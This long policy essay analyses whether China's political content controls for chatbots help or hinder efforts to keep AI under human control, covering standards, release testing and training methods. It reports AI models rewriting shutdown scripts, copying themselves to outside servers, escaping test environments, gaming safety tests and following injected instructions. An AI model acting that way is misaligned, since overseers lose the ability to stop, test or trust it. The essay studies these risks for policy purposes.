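The Party's top theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on keeping technology as a human tool, *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), under the pen name Wen Ping. The journal dates it July 15, two days before Xi's Shanghai keynote, though Rebecca Arcesati, who drew attention to it in the DigiChina collection, places it one day before. If fear for Party rule lies behind the official warnings, a Party theorist writing for Party members should be well placed to say so.

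Wen Ping worries instead that people may stop judging for themselves and accept whatever an algorithm tells them, and that work may shrink to labelling data and tidying up processes for machines. The "deeper danger" arises when AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people can neither understand nor question its decisions. People would then lose their mastery of technology and become data points in its calculations.

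Wen Ping blames a Western habit of valuing efficiency above everything, and draws on Marx and the Chinese classics to oppose it. Marx regarded machines as extensions of human powers that should not come to dominate people. The Book of Changes separates the Way from the implement, and Wen Ping concludes that the Way must govern the implement. The essay proposes new laws, ethics reviews from research to deployment, clearer responsibility for companies, and better public understanding of algorithms, but it does not propose testing whether a model stops when told to.

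The essay never uses the term 失控 (loss of control) and never mentions a threat to Party rule. Chen openly lists AI's threats to political security, so the subject isn't taboo, and caution doesn't seem to explain the second omission. The essay can still be read politically, because the Party wants to hold the power to distribute information and resources and would not like private companies' algorithms to exercise it. The essay even objects to algorithms dominating "institutional design". But it argues on behalf of humanity and the public, so the reader has to infer the Party's interest.

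The essay raises a bigger problem for the carry-over argument. It describes AI, however complex, as essentially human labour in material form. Such a thing can't have ambitions, so it can't be a rival centre of power as Ma or a general could. On this view, the danger lies in people deferring to AI. This is close to Harari's scenario, in which the off switch works but the ruler no longer wants to use it. Fear of that outcome would lead to rules about which decisions officials may delegate to AI, but would do little to stop an agent from copying itself to a rented server.

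The official line may contain both fears. Wen Ping writes that the more powerful the technology becomes, the more promptly (越要及时) institutional rules must keep pace. Two days later, Xi used the same construction in his keynote, but said that measures to prevent loss of control must keep pace. He also asked how humans should get along with machines that think, which gives machines a more active role than Wen Ping's essay does. In a People's Daily (2026) interview five days after the keynote, the scholar Zhu Konglin answered that question partly in terms of social order. He said that without clear rules for living with AI, social conflicts could grow quickly as people argued over responsibility or fell behind in access to the technology. A party that wants stability has good reason to worry about such conflicts, even if every AI system obeys its owner.

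### Other places the fear could come from

Xiaomeng Lu's explanation is that Chinese leaders became more concerned as Chinese models approached the frontier. This fits a change in their speeches. She writes in the DigiChina collection that they used to mention safety near the end, if at all, while Xi's keynote gave it a prominent place. The explanation is plausible because a model's developer is the first to face the danger that it will escape control, while a country that only uses weaker models from abroad can leave much of the worrying to their developers.

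The other motive Lu suggests is credibility abroad. More than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state signed a 2025 call for binding international limits on AI, and China's leaders gain by showing such people that they share their concerns. They gain most in countries choosing between Chinese and American models. But Lu also notes that China still requires little of the developers of the underlying models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its leaders are very frightened.

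Chinese scientists discussed the danger long before officials did. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, who later led the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, published an article about a "superbrain" that could improve itself, and admitted that it might turn out to be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks). The paper, which Logogram finds confused in places, names "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of risk. In 2024, TC260's first loss-of-control scenario included an AI that becomes self-aware. Chinese scientists had already raised this odd idea, though the committee may not have borrowed it from Huang, since science fiction is full of self-aware machines.

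According to MIRI, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and a May 2023 statement on AI risk. In a 2024 interview, he said a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. His arguments, like Andrew Yao's warnings about deceptive models, are about the survival of humanity, not the Party.

Such people have access to the officials who write policy. The Economist reports that the Party relies on a circle of trusted academics for advice on regulating AI companies, because it recognises that the companies' interests may differ from its own. Some scientists write the standards themselves. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. At its first meeting, on March 31, 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks. His vice-chairs include officials from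 the cyber emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

But scientists' statements should also be read with caution. Logogram notes that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party in public, and that some repeat messages on instruction. They can speak more freely when top leaders have not settled on a position, so their statements from before 2024 are better evidence of their own views than what they say now. Many of the statements come from Chinese-language talks to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to be meant to impress foreigners. Some speakers also have commercial interests. Zhang Bo, for example, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems.

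Officials could also be responding to public anxiety about losing jobs to AI. The Economist reports that a state think tank found the share of workers who feared AI might replace them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking about a dozen people who advise on Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. Jobs came sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the rest. He calls the surveys very unscientific, and the samples are tiny, but a rise of four places is still notable. Taxi drivers in Wuhan have petitioned the government to slow the spread of driverless cabs. Open debate may understate how people feel, since Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the lack of resistance to control rather than consent.

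The Party can fear unrest from AI-driven unemployment without fearing that AI will escape control. Angry unemployed workers are a familiar danger to the Party, and even perfectly obedient AI could produce millions of them. Fear of unrest would explain why leaders now talk more about AI risk in general, but not why a standards committee would write about models that copy themselves.

Incidents explain some of that, at least recently. In late March 2026, more than a hundred driverless taxis in Wuhan suddenly stopped, stranding passengers on highways for up to two hours. Senior officials, including some from the Ministry of Public Security, met soon afterwards to discuss such failures. By September, Framework 3.0 was citing reports of models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts.

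### What dates and authors can show

The Party's intolerance of rivals is much older than the official concern about runaway AI, so it does not explain well why the concern appeared when it did. Xi was already in charge during what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, from 2017 to early 2020, when the government concentrated on rapid development. A political scare and a technological one then came almost together, when protests against covid restrictions spread through Chinese cities in late November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If insecurity readily turned into fear of autonomous AI, that fear would naturally have appeared in the rules that followed in 2023, but they dealt with forbidden content instead.

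TC260's first sentence on deceptive and self-copying AI, in February 2024, also came too early for some of the other explanations. Chinese models were still well behind the frontier, and DeepSeek didn't release DeepSeek-V3, the model that first startled the outside world, until that December. OpenClaw didn't exist, and Sheehan's respondents ranked jobs near the bottom. By contrast, Zeng had spoken at the UN Security Council seven months before, and China had joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. The scientists and the international debate are therefore the best candidates for how the idea got into Chinese policy. Timing can't separate the two, because the same people took part in both.

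All the possible causes were present by the time Xi took up loss of control in 2026, so the date he first raised it helps show which of them could have prompted him. The Economist reports that he raised a technical loss of control over frontier AI in a speech early in the year, perhaps for the first time. But Arcesati describes his January remarks as a warning about future technologies in general, and the official summary of that month's Politburo session doesn't mention AI. If The Economist is right, Xi's concern came before the OpenClaw craze and the stranded taxis, so those incidents can't have started it. If he first raised it in July, they might have.

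Fear for Party rule could still have contributed to fear of AI escaping control in a weaker way. Scientists may have supplied the idea, while the Party's habits of control made leaders unusually willing to listen. The phrase "always under human control" would easily appeal to leaders who want everything under control. The public evidence neither confirms this explanation nor rules it out.

Evidence of who proposed the passages on runaway AI in China's standards would be more revealing than further speeches. A scientist chairs Zhou's working group and one of his deputies is a police researcher, so the finished standards won't show which of them asked for such a passage. Earlier drafts and members' comments might. If the police institute or the MSS proposed these passages and justified them by the needs of Party rule, that would be strong evidence that fear for Party rule leads to fear of AI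 escaping control. If the scientists proposed them and the security bodies only added hacking and illegal content, the two fears would look largely separate among the people who write the standards. For Xi and his colleagues, the most useful documents would be the briefings they received before the 2026 speeches, which could show whether they were told of a danger to humanity, to China's reputation or to the Party.

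## Can rules built for political content also guard against AI escaping control?

China's system for controlling chatbots might help contain runaway AI even if fear for Party rule never led any official to worry about that risk. Customs inspectors hired to look for banned books can also look for explosives. Whether the system would help depends mainly on what its existing checks can detect, rather than on officials' motives.

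### The case for reusing the release gate

The checks that a company must clear before it offers a chatbot to the public amount to a release gate. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how these checks worked in 2024, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. The lawyers said that a company has to give the provincial cyberspace authorities test accounts before launch. Officials, or by some accounts outside agencies working for them, then test the model, and the company may have to fine-tune it several times before they are satisfied. A company can't formally fail, but the repeated testing and fine-tuning can go on for a long time.

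In practice, officials can keep a chatbot off the market, and they gained this power without much new law. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms told companies to file within ten working days of launching a service. The 2023 regulation on generative AI uses almost the same words about filing and security assessments, yet officials turned the procedure into repeated testing before launch. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice came first and formal law-making might follow. Officials added content tests this way, so they could probably add tests for dangerous abilities too.

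Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher on the Chinese AI market, makes this argument in detail in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. The title refers to Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities led Washington to improvise controls within a month in June 2026. Chinese inspectors already collect information about training data, algorithms and safety controls. He thinks Beijing would need only new standards that define which models need a review and what evidence developers must file. Developers would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, report retraining and new tools, and accept conditions on who may use the model.

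China also has people who are used to applying written safety rules. The 2025 standard from SAMR and SAC requires companies to train and test the staff who label data, and to repeat both periodically. Staff can't review their own labels. The standard also suggests retesting a model after every update. This would matter even more for dangerous abilities than for political content, since a new version may be able to do things the old one couldn't.

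China may soon do more capability testing before models are released, as Kendra Schaefer forecasts in the DigiChina collection, but those tests might not check whether a model obeys an order to stop. In July 2026, for example, the authorities began building a safety benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations, the journalist Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

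The regulator's workload is another obstacle. One of the lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings, when only about 190 models had completed the process. The total has since passed 1,200, and seriously testing an agent takes far longer than asking a set of questions. However, most of these services don't need such a test. The CAC was already considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models, and only a few Chinese developers train models near the frontier.

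### Taking an agent through the gate

The developer of the power company's agent, the one that copied itself to a rented server, probably wouldn't have to take it through this procedure. The rules cover content services for the public, and this agent works for a single company and mostly produces commands. But suppose regulators had closed that gap and the developer had had to complete the procedure beforehand.

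The data checks would remove forbidden text before training. Regulators could extend them to instructions for making weapons or malware, which would reduce misuse. But the checks could hardly remove the knowledge the agent needed to escape, because issuing passwords and renting servers are ordinary tasks for a system administrator.

Testers could use the question bank to ask the agent whether it would accept a shutdown, but it would pass by answering yes. They would learn more by asking it to help someone copy an AI system out of a company's network, because a refusal would show some resistance to misuse. Neither answer would show what the agent does when a shutdown would leave its task unfinished.

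The inspection for backdoors comes closer to guarding against loss of control, since it looks for hidden behaviour as well as forbidden answers. But a backdoor is a trigger that someone has planted, and the grid agent had none. It was only carrying out its assigned task.

Test accounts are probably the most useful part of the gate. An official with an account could give the agent a job on a simulated grid and then order it to stop. The official would need the simulation, the right tools, enough time and the skill to read a long record of actions. The standard's exam for labelling staff covers laws, labelling rules, software, data security and the ability to spot risks. Someone who can recognise a separatist slogan may still miss that the agent has created an account it didn't need.

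Retesting after updates would also help, but the agent could become more dangerous without an update if the power company connected it to another system. Hogue-Spears's proposal covers this case because he counts new tools as a change that developers should report.

After launch, the provider screens what users type and what the model answers. This screening would miss a command to disconnect a substation, because the command contains no forbidden words and looks like routine work. Suspending the service would stop an agent running on the developer's servers, but not a copy running elsewhere.

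China could thus reuse mostly administrative tools, namely the authority to demand tests, access to the model, and the power to delay a launch. It would have to build the tests themselves almost from scratch.

### One question and one task

In a content test, a tester might ask a chatbot to write a speech in favour of Tibetan independence. A reviewer reads the answer and can decide in seconds whether it passes.

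In a test of behaviour, the tester gives an agent a long job on an isolated computer. Partway through, the agent learns that a script will soon shut it down, and it has the access needed to change the script. The tester then checks what the agent did.

| | Content test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester supplies | One request | A job, tools and a simulated computer system |
| What the tester examines | The answer | The actions and their effects |
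| What counts as failure | Forbidden text | A disabled shutdown script, even if the final answer is polite |
| If the same failure happens in real use | The provider can delete the answer | People may be unable to undo the action |

DeepSeek paid for tests of this second kind in 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers loss of control along with cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and manipulation. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in scripted tests without added guardrails, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) adds that the assessment found safety gains but also safeguards that users can bypass.

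DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for the assessment, which raises a worry about independence, but the terms protected that independence fairly well. Concordia AI says that it designed and ran the tests itself, that the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment was also voluntary and unusual. Nine leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by mid-September, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

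The pass marks from content testing wouldn't transfer either. The standard accepts a model if at least 90% of its answers are clean. Imagine an agent that does much better and breaks a rule in only 1% of its steps, independently each time. In a job of 200 steps, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Even with one violation in every 10,000 steps, about 2% of such jobs would include one. That would be a poor result for an agent that can cut off a city's electricity, though it would be excellent for a chatbot, whose provider can filter out or apologise for the occasional bad answer.

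Testers also can't avoid the problem by asking a model about itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Behavioural tests for deception gave the most robust evidence. Tests of a model's knowledge about itself were hard to interpret, because a model may repeat what it has memorised.

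Behaviour tests have their own serious weakness, because a model may act differently when it suspects a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. If a chatbot follows the rules only during tests, it will soon give a forbidden answer in public, where the provider can see it and retrain the model. An agent's first failure outside the laboratory, however, might be irreversible.

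Uuk and colleagues found no study that scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. They doubt that responsible researchers could ever produce such a study of the most dangerous properties, since nobody should release an AI onto the internet to see whether it spreads. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which rates the quality of the evidence rather than the probability, and they looked only at models available up to mid-2025. A good behaviour test before release would therefore catch some dangerous agents, but a pass would not prove that an agent is safe.

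China has people who can write such tests, including at Concordia. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found measurable early signs of the abilities involved in loss of control. Fudan also helped draft the 2025 content standard, so the university has links to both kinds of expertise.

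### Kimi K3 and the models outside the gate

In August 2026, the American cybersecurity firm Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get out of a test environment from the UK AI Security Institute (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026; Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, 2026). Unlike some American models in similar incidents that summer, Kimi K3 did not try to break into other organisations' systems.

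This falls short of loss of control as defined at the start, because nothing in the reports suggests that people were unable to stop the model. But the model crossed a boundary its testers had set, and no list of political questions would have revealed that it could. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, was more worried about misuse. He said the model's lack of guardrails makes it very good for hacking.

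Government testers from the British institute and its American counterpart evaluated Kimi K3 together in July and found much the same. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reports that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. It completed a long simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block the offensive tasks.

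An earlier version, Kimi K2.6, had declined to help plan a petition in Chinese cities. The two results come from different versions and different tests, so they don't prove that one model would do both, but they suggest that a developer can train a model to be very cautious about Chinese politics and still leave it willing to attack a computer network.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so the last chance to act on a bad test result was before its release. This makes the pre-release review more valuable if it includes the right tests. But a company that published a model's weights without offering a public service in China would apparently not have to go through the review.

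Some developers have started to take their own precautions. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Hogue-Spears expects that if a Chinese model reached the level of Mythos, the government would first run controlled tests at trusted institutions, then allow monitored online access, and later permit a reduced public version. He thinks the hardest decision would be whether to release the weights openly, because open weights are China's most successful way of spreading its models abroad.

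The exemption for internal use may be a bigger gap. A developer can let an agent write code and run experiments on its own servers for months before it has to file anything with regulators. If the agent escaped during that period, even a good test before public release would come too late. Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI, and such a law could require tests before a powerful model first gets access to the developer's own systems. This would add a new check at an earlier stage, although the same officials might run it.

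### One set of training methods for two purposes

Political control and safety overlap more in training than in testing. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that AI alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. These researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, using methods that Ball and Hackemann call "purpose-agnostic tools".

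Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, works the same way whatever the subject. A model produces several answers to a request, and reviewers choose the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. If reviewers prefer refusals, the model can learn to refuse to discuss the killings of 1989 as readily as it learns to refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Engineers could also have reviewers compare records of AI agents at work and prefer the agents that stopped when told to.

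The same is true before and after this stage. Engineers can filter bomb recipes or banned history out of the training data, which is expensive but changes the information stored in the model. They can also give the finished model a hidden instruction or add a separate filter, which is cheap and quick to change but leaves the stored information as it was.

Chinese companies appear to have extensive systems for testing and correcting models. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the CAC requires 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. These figures are at least ten times the minimums in the written standard. If they are right, the procedure is more demanding and more political than the standard suggests, and companies already have large teams writing test cases and correcting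 models.

The natural reply to the "censor's toolkit" argument is that the same technique can serve different purposes, and Ball and Hackemann largely accept this. They don't want alignment research to stop, because badly aligned AI could do serious harm as it acts with more autonomy and less oversight. They also consider the objection that a government can censor AI by other means, such as banning foreign models, as China does. This weakens their case only a little, since someone would still have to train domestic models to be politically obedient.

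The reply also implies a limit to what China gains from its experience with censorship. If the method has no purpose of its own, a company with 10,000 political refusal prompts could use its pipeline to teach an agent to accept shutdown, but someone would first have to write the scenarios and pay for the work.

A more fundamental difference is that a censor needs only outward compliance. A chatbot that "held" forbidden opinions but never expressed them would satisfy the CAC. A power company, however, needs its AI agent to stay correctable even when nobody is watching and the agent could get away with something. Training on reviewers' preferences rewards whatever looks good to the reviewers, so an agent may learn only to look obedient rather than to be obedient. That distinction hardly matters for political content, but it is most of the problem in preventing loss of control.

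Better methods would also help censors. Many people get around a model's restrictions with jailbreaks, prompts that trick it into answering. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks insure against a loss of freedom, much like the software people use to get past internet censorship. Some of the defences that stop a hacker from hijacking an agent would also stop a Chinese student from getting an accurate answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. A foreign laboratory that shares such defences with Chinese developers for safety can't control whether the developers also use them for censorship.

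### Does political training make a model less reliable?

Political training might also make models worse at unrelated work, in which case the existing gate would do some harm to safety as well as fail to test for it. The best-known evidence is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study of the model DeepSeek-R1 by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike.

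CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only a short description of the client, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans. The description had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the description and ran each combination of task and description five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second AI model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5.

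R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the client was not described, and in 27.2% when the client was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Mentions of the Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left the administrator's page open to anyone. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for a football fan club had much milder ones.

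The headline figure comes from fairly small samples. Each version of the description yielded 250 programs, of which 68 were vulnerable in the Tibetan case and about 48 in the baseline. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or about four of the 120 comparisons with the baseline. Stronger evidence is that the effect appeared for several subjects the Party is especially sensitive about.

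The AI judge's scores are also imperfect. A person checked 85 of them and found that the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. But program code can contain words like "Uyghur", which could produce a false difference if they affected the judge.

CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have led R1 to associate these groups with something negative, and that this association then affected the code it wrote. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this kind of spillover, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write bad code for these groups, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

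The same pattern could have other causes. R1 may have learned the negative associations from state media and other hostile text on the Chinese internet, without any special political training by DeepSeek. Or a model may write worse code for any client that it links with danger. CrowdStrike's list also included the Islamic State, which has bad associations in every country. Comparing R1's code for that group with its code for the Uyghurs would help to tell these explanations apart.

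Filters on DeepSeek's website can't be the cause, because CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model directly. A smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases. This suggests the pattern can pass from one model to another through ordinary answers, but it doesn't show where R1 acquired it.

R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these, its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but it then replied that it couldn't help. For keeping control of AI, this mismatch matters more than the refusal, which is harmless in itself, because one way to supervise an agent is to read its reasoning and step in before it acts. If political training can make a model's actions differ from its written plan, it could make such supervision less reliable. CrowdStrike did not test this in agents.

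Political adjustments have also had unintended effects outside China. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after changes that included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect". Uren (2025), on the website Lawfare, discussed Grok and DeepSeek together as models that follow a party line. The Grok case is only loosely similar because it came from a hidden instruction rather than training, but it shows that an attempt to change a model's politics can change more than its developers wanted.

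Insecure code makes it easier for an outsider to take over whatever the code runs, but this is different from losing control of the AI itself. R1 also dates from January 2025, and newer models may not have the problem. A cleaner experiment would give political training to one of two copies of the same model, then compare the code they write and how they respond to an order to stop. Chinese developers could do this more easily than anyone else because they have the training data and the versions of their models from before political training. If the politically trained copy did worse, regulators would have a good reason to exempt models that run power grids and factories from political training, since these models rarely need to discuss politically sensitive topics such as Tibet.

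## Does political control crowd out work on AI escaping control?

Methods that serve censorship can also serve safety, but only if somebody has time to adapt them. A tester who spends the week updating forbidden keywords can't spend it watching how an agent reacts to a shutdown order. Political controls hold back China's work on runaway AI in this way only if the tester's employer would otherwise have assigned her to safety work. It might instead have had her make the chatbot more entertaining.

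Political control could crowd out work on AI escaping control in three ways. It could take up companies' money and staff, and the attention of leaders, who can push only a few issues at a time. It could also keep bad news from reaching the government, because officials will hear about fewer accidents if the state punishes people for sharing embarrassing information. A country can avoid one of these problems and still have another. For example, its ministers might care a great deal about runaway AI but never learn that a laboratory nearly lost control of an agent.

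### Displacement or a low starting point

Suppose a developer has 40 people working on political content and two on loss of control. The ratio looks bad, but it doesn't show displacement. That depends on how many people would work on loss of control if the political rules didn't exist. Call that number L₀, the actual number L₁, and the number working on political content P. The rate of displacement is

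d = (L₀ − L₁) ÷ P

If the company would have had only two people on loss of control anyway, d is 0 and the company has a low starting point. If it would have had ten, d is 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2, so every five people on political content mean one fewer on loss of control. The rate can also be negative. A company that set up its first safety team to satisfy the censors might otherwise have had nobody on loss of control, in which case d is −0.05.

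Nobody can observe L₀, so the evidence has to be indirect. A developer with no public users in mainland China is not subject to the content rules. If displacement is real, such a developer should do more work on loss of control than a similar company with a popular chatbot. Another test is how companies respond when the political burden changes. In 2025, for instance, the content standard changed the required sizes of its word lists and question banks to reference values. If companies then moved staff to agent tests, that would point to displacement, but if they released products faster instead, political work was not the main obstacle to such testing.

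### What the security minister put on his list

Chen Yixin's article of September 2026 helps show which AI dangers get attention, because his ministry guards the regime and he had room to name six. The table summarises them from the Chinese wording in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

| Risk | Chen's examples | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political, institutional and ideological security | Deepfakes, automated accounts, cheap political rumours | Hostile forces |
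| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Some countries and organisations |
| Espionage and leaks | AI-assisted data gathering, sensitive data typed into foreign products, OpenClaw | Foreign spies and careless users |
| Unbalanced technological development | Export controls, monopolised standards, closed-source products | Countries with a lead in AI |
| Disruption of social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | The technology and outdated laws |
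| Changes in warfare | AI for intelligence and targeting in the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran | Armed forces with better AI |

The word 失控 (loss of control) doesn't appear in this list. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), an English summary of the article, doesn't mention AI escaping human control either. Chen comes closest under social governance, but he is discussing whom to blame for an automated decision, a problem that can arise even if people can stop the system at any time. He criticizes OpenClaw because outsiders can take over users' devices and data.

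In his list of the dangers he considers major, Minister Chen puts political security first and leaves out AI escaping control, as one would expect if political security had crowded out concern about that risk. A passing mention of it elsewhere in the article would matter less than its omission from the list.

But only one of the six items concerns political content. Four of the others are mainly about foreign rivals' hackers, spies, export controls and armies. If something took the place that loss of control might have had, it was more likely rivalry than political control. Caixin's text of the article opens by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. In Cowhig's translation, Chen then sets out Xi's thinking on AI in eight points. The first treats AI as a strategic industry, and the second makes innovation the driving force and security the baseline.

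Another explanation is a division of labour among officials, which seems more likely than a lack of room for work on loss of control. Chen runs a counterintelligence service, which investigates people, and most of the six risks he lists involve people's actions. Other officials may be responsible for loss of control. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference. The keywords of Jiemian's report on the event, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), include 失控 ("loss of control"), so the subject probably came up. Chen's article appeared in the CAC's magazine, and Martin notes that one day later the CAC released a framework that treats loss of control as a core risk.

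Chen's proposals could serve political control or help prevent AI from escaping human control. According to China Daily, he wants a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, more research on where AI is heading, and faster legislation on its development and use. The platform's staff could watch for agents that ignore their operators, or they could track rumours. What they monitor will be better evidence than the order of Chen's list for judging whether political control is displacing work on AI escaping control.

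### Official attention since 2024

Official writing on loss of control has grown alongside political regulation, though it should have shrunk if attention were a fixed quantity. The number of chatbots on file has risen more than sixfold since 2024. Over the same period, loss of control went from one sentence in a technical document to a principle of national guidance and a theme of Xi's speeches.

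State media have also discussed AI escaping control. In an August People's Daily commentary, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, Meng (2026) described that July's intrusion by escaped OpenAI models as a loss of control (失控). Zhang's December 1 essay in the same paper covers remedies more fully, including close monitoring of high-risk systems, auditable records, a human fallback, regular emergency drills, and named posts responsible for safety. The essay does not mention political or ideological security.

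Meng also reports that the authorities have ordered a mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for agent applications. In Chinese standard-setting, such an order (下达) normally starts the drafting, so companies don't have to comply yet. The order is still evidence against the strong version of the crowding-out claim, under which binding rules would cover only political content.

Official texts are easy to produce, though, while leaders have limited working hours. The texts can also mention loss of control and then turn to other risks. Xinhua's explanation of Xi's July speech warned against AI getting out of control and harming human welfare, but its concrete examples of danger were algorithmic bias, information bubbles and the misuse of personal data. A local official who read this would probably work on privacy. Ordinary consumer protection, rather than political control,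 would then be crowding out work on loss of control.

The history of China's ministries gives the crowding-out hypothesis better support. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy until about 2020, while the CAC had a marginal role. The CAC then became the dominant regulator, wrote binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and made control of information the main purpose of AI regulation. In September 2021, as the science ministry was losing influence to the CAC, a committee under the ministry wrote that people may stop an AI system at any time. TC260, the CAC's standards committee, wrote its sentence on deceptive and self-copying AI 29 months later.

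This is the most plausible case of political control crowding out work on AI escaping control at the top level. It isn't conclusive, because the science ministry had overseen years of minimal regulation and might never have put its norms into practice anyway.

### What companies test and what they skip

Company practice looks worse than official attention. Concordia AI found in an earlier count that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. In the September 2026 count, only 31 of 857 releases had safety results. That share is lower because the count is by release, so a company that publishes one evaluation and then releases fifty more models gets little credit. Both counts miss private work, such as DeepSeek's reported self-replication tests.

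American government testers have measured political content and resistance to misuse in the same models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many false or misleading Party narratives as American models did. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks.

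These results don't show that Chinese developers spend their effort on politics and have none left for safety. A model can pick up Party narratives from state media without any effort by the company, so the political result is weak evidence of how staff spent their time. The tests also compared Chinese models with American ones, whose developers differ in money, experience and legal duties as well as in censorship. Resisting misuse is also different from accepting a shutdown, although an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions has at least escaped its operator's control.

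Scarce computing power is the easiest alternative explanation to check. A company that ran 1,000 agent tests, each using 2 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), would use 2 billion tokens. Chen puts China's daily use at more than 140 trillion, or about 1.6 billion a second, so the tests would use as much computing as the country does in little more than a second. Repeating them a hundred times would use about two minutes' worth. A lack of chips therefore can't explain why a company fails to test a model it has already trained. It could hold back research that involves training many versions of a model, but Singer and Sheehan judge that the American chip controls of October 2022 had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied.

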